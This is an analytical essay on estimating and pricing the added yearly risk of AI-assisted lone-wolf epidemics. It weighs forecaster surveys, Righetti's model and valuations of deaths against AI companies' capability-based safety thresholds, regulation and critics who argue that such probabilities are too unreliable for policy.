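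Selecting the most accurate forecasters does not settle the yearly risk either. Parry and colleagues scored respondents on 12 questions with known answers, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards, compared with 0.3% and 0.2% for the full panel. But in the first survey, a quarter of these top forecasters gave 0.01% or less, and another quarter gave 0.725% or more, which is over seventy times as high. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100.

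## Can such figures guide decisions?

A company or government may have to decide whether to add a safeguard before anyone knows which forecasters to believe. If it has set a limit on acceptable risk, it may not need an exact probability, only to know whether the estimate is above or below that limit. The estimate and the limit have to measure the same thing.

### Putting a price on the extra deaths

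In Righetti's coaching scenario, AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Righetti converts the extra 12,000 into money using the value of a statistical life, the amount a government is willing to spend to prevent one death on average. The figure is about $8.75 million and comes from the US disaster agency FEMA:

12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion a year

This leaves out illness, lost schooling and economic damage. If AI also helps discover a more dangerous virus, the increase is 50,000 deaths, or about $440 billion.

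The $105 billion depends on whose estimate one uses, and on which part of the range.

| Measure of the increase in the coaching scenario | Extra deaths per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Medians of the six expert reviewers | 2,000 | $18 billion |
| Medians of all eleven reviewers | 6,000 | $53 billion |
| Righetti's medians | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| Means of lognormal curves fitted to Righetti's results | About 50,000 | About $440 billion |
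| Upper ends of Righetti's ranges | 270,000 | $2.4 trillion |

Someone weighing costs against benefits should use the means, because medians give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Righetti puts the cost at $10 billion to $1 trillion. The top of that range looks too low, since the same passage gives an upper figure of 250,000 deaths, a loss that would be valued at $2.2 trillion.

Some decisions don't depend on which row is used. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and prevents half of the extra deaths pays for itself if AI adds at least 229 deaths a year, and even the lower ends of Righetti's ranges differ by about 1,050 deaths. An equally effective measure that costs $100 billion needs about 23,000 extra deaths, so it pays for itself on Righetti's means but not on the medians. Both calculations assume that AI has reached the capability in the scenario and that attackers don't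 switch to another route.

Righetti similarly concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and compares targeted safeguards to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

### Comparing an estimate with a limit

Righetti also concludes that the coaching scenario would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company adds safeguards to its models. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. The scenario's 12,000 deaths fit this definition. Its $105 billion in damage exceeds the $100 billion threshold given in Righetti's summary, but it is not hundreds of billions.

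A bigger problem is that OpenAI's definition describes the size of an event, while Righetti's 12,000 is a yearly average. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would count as severe harm whether its probability was 1% or one in a billion. If yearly averages counted, the baseline of 2,000 deaths, which doesn't involve AI, would arguably qualify too.

The UK government's National Risk Register plots likelihood and impact on separate axes of a grid. Righetti plots the scenarios on a simplified version and finds that AI moves the risk of a lone-wolf epidemic into a more concerning category. Such a result can depend on where the bands begin. Suppose the likelihood bands changed at 0.1%, 1% and 10% a year. Righetti's estimate, which rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, would just cross into the next band, but the median expert reviewer's estimate, which rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, would stay in the same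 one.

Using the upper end of the interval would put the coaching scenario in the top band, at almost 13% a year. But the upper end of the baseline is 1.4%, so the baseline would also move up a band. Comparing the upper end for AI with the middle of the baseline attributes to AI uncertainty that is already in the baseline.

A cautious decision maker could instead limit the chance that the harm exceeds some amount. On the fitted curves, the chance that lone-wolf epidemics cause more than $100 billion of expected harm a year is about 15% in the baseline and 55% in the coaching scenario. This approach uses the whole range and shows the effect of AI more clearly than either upper end does.

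### What companies and regulators do

AI companies mostly base their safety thresholds on what a model can do, without stating a probability of harm. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI associates the High threshold with a "significantly increased likelihood" of attacks but doesn't say how large an increase is significant. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds also describe capabilities.

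Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

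These scores measure how closely the companies follow one approach to risk management. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI and took their criteria from an earlier proposal that one of them had led. They also graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do in private. But readers can easily check the finding about risk tolerance by seeing whether each framework includes a probability.

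OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to stating one. It explains how the company complies with California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it says that OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from biological and other weapons. However, it includes no estimates and no numerical limit. Its three risk tiers again describe capabilities, and the second repeats the High threshold almost word for word. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, the company said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

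The newer document also covers much smaller events, including any incident in which an AI model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Righetti's model covers only large epidemics, so a company could not use it alone to estimate the risk from all these events.

Regulators have not supplied a number either. Companies can sign the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must have a risk management framework. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes a December 2024 draft in which companies were asked when they would stop development because they could not keep risk "below an unacceptable level". That wording lets each company decide what is unacceptable. California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation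 of their own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and a developer can make its rules harder to break by keeping them vague.

Capability thresholds can still lead to action. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in September 2026, the first model to do so, which required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was already rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI can therefore measure how much computing a safeguard uses, but without an estimate of the harm prevented, it can't show that this is too much or too little.

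### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on forecasts of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of good forecasts. No past event resembles extinction from AI, and there is no theory of it like the one for asteroid impacts, which scientists can use to extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones.

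A forecaster's good track record gives little reason to trust their estimates of rare events, because scoring rules barely penalise overestimates of such events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

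They add that this rule rewards forecasters for guessing high when they are unsure, since a forecast of zero carries an infinite penalty if the event happens. The effect is milder for the figures in the 2025 biology survey. Someone who says 0.3% when the truth is 1.5% loses about 1.7 times as much, on average, as someone who says 1.5% when the truth is 0.3%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the release of open-weight models, owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. They do not object to companies using such forecasts privately.

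The argument is weaker for epidemics than for extinction because researchers have centuries of data on natural epidemics, some records of biological plots, and at least one laboratory trial. The argument applies most strongly to the rate at which people would try to start an epidemic, where the evidence is thin and plausible values differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish forecasts that come with a clear explanation from surveys that simply add up researchers' numbers, and they think policymakers should ignore the surveys. By that standard, a government has more reason to use Righetti's model than an unexplained median of 0.3%, even if the model is no more accurate.

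*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that nobody can avoid such judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a forecast without a number. The reply points out that people understand phrases like "very unlikely" very differently, while numbers make it clear when two people disagree and by how much.

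A decision about a safeguard can imply an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a company declines to buy the $1 billion safeguard that prevents half of the extra deaths. If it values each life at $8.75 million, it is acting as though AI adds fewer than 229 expected deaths a year. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that means an added probability below about 0.009% a year, or one in 11,000. The company may not have thought about the decision in these terms, or it may be ignoring harm it wouldn't have to pay for, and writing down its probability estimate would show which.

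This reply shows that people need a view about the probability, but not that anyone's view is accurate. Judging whether the risk is above or below an implied limit of one in 11,000 is also much easier than estimating it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The cheap safeguard makes sense across all of Righetti's range, but would not help if the risk were negligible. The dispute therefore matters most for expensive measures, which are worth their cost at some estimates in the range but not at others.

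### Is there enough evidence for the threat models?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues question whether researchers have shown that AI increases the danger at all. Kapoor also co-wrote the paper, so the two objections are not entirely independent. Several other co-authors worked at companies that develop AI models. They reviewed studies of chatbots that help people plan an attack and of specialised AI tools that help design harmful agents. Two planning studies, with 45 and 100 participants, compared AI with the internet alone and found no statistically significant benefit. A third reported a minor benefit but didn't make clear whether it was statistically significant. The same consultancy took part in all three.

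Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular concerns about the models of the time. However, small studies can miss real effects, and their review predates the models of 2026. The later eight-week laboratory trial found no clear benefit on the core tasks, which supports part of their case.

Their more lasting criticism is that access to information is only an early step. They recommend studying the whole chain, including materials, skills and equipment, rather than only a model's biological knowledge. Chain models are meant to do this, so the criticism applies more to capability thresholds, which rely on an assumed link of unstated strength between a test result and real harm.

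An explicit model also lets sceptics enter their own values, and Righetti's report comes with an online calculator for doing so. Someone who thinks AI gives attackers no practical help can leave every input at baseline, and the answer stays at 0.15% a year. The reviewers' answers show where others disagree. For example, the median expert's estimate of how many people could carry out an attack with AI available was about a third of Righetti's. More evidence about how much AI helps novices could narrow that gap, but debating whether the risk is "serious" probably would not. Publishing the inputs also lets outsiders find mistakes, such as the assassination rate that seems to be forty times too high.

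### What a limit on risk would require

Koessler and colleagues (2024), whose proposal Raman and colleagues discuss, argued for thresholds based on risk, meaning likelihood and impact together. To apply such a threshold, a company would need to estimate the absolute probability of the harm by every route. It would also need a rule for handling uncertainty. If the threshold were 1% a year, Righetti's interval of 0.15% to 13% for the coaching scenario would leave it unclear whether the risk was above or below it. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and say that estimates for rare catastrophes may suggest a very broad range instead of a clear line.

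They recommend choosing "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety for errors in the estimate. Setting that margin requires some idea of how large the errors could be. The margin also has to apply to marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds, rather than to total risk. A tenfold margin on a 1% limit for total risk would mean acting at 0.1%, but Righetti's baseline is already 0.15%, so that threshold would be exceeded before AI added anything.

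To judge whether a model's marginal risk is minimal or substantial, Raman and colleagues recommend comparing the model with an appropriate base case. The choice of base case matters because, as Stelling and colleagues found, several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk compared with the best model already available. Ten successive releases that each add 0.1 points would all pass, but together they would add one percentage point. Comparison with a fixed base case, such as OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021, would show the total increase.

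A company could also start from a limit on risk and work out the corresponding capability threshold. Suppose the company allows AI to add 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of a lone-wolf epidemic, and suppose AI helps only science graduates in the laboratory. The next table uses Righetti's other baseline values to show how much the graduates' success rate would have to rise to reach that limit.

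| Graduates who try each year | Gain in laboratory success that reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per million (middle of the median superforecaster's range) | 1 percentage point |
| 0.03 per million (Righetti's model) | 3 percentage points |
| 0.001 per million (best guess in Righetti's appendix) | 96 percentage points |

The same limit could therefore rule out a barely measurable improvement or allow almost any improvement. At the two higher rates, the company would also need much larger trials, because a trial the size of the eight-week one can't reliably distinguish a gain of one or three points from no gain.
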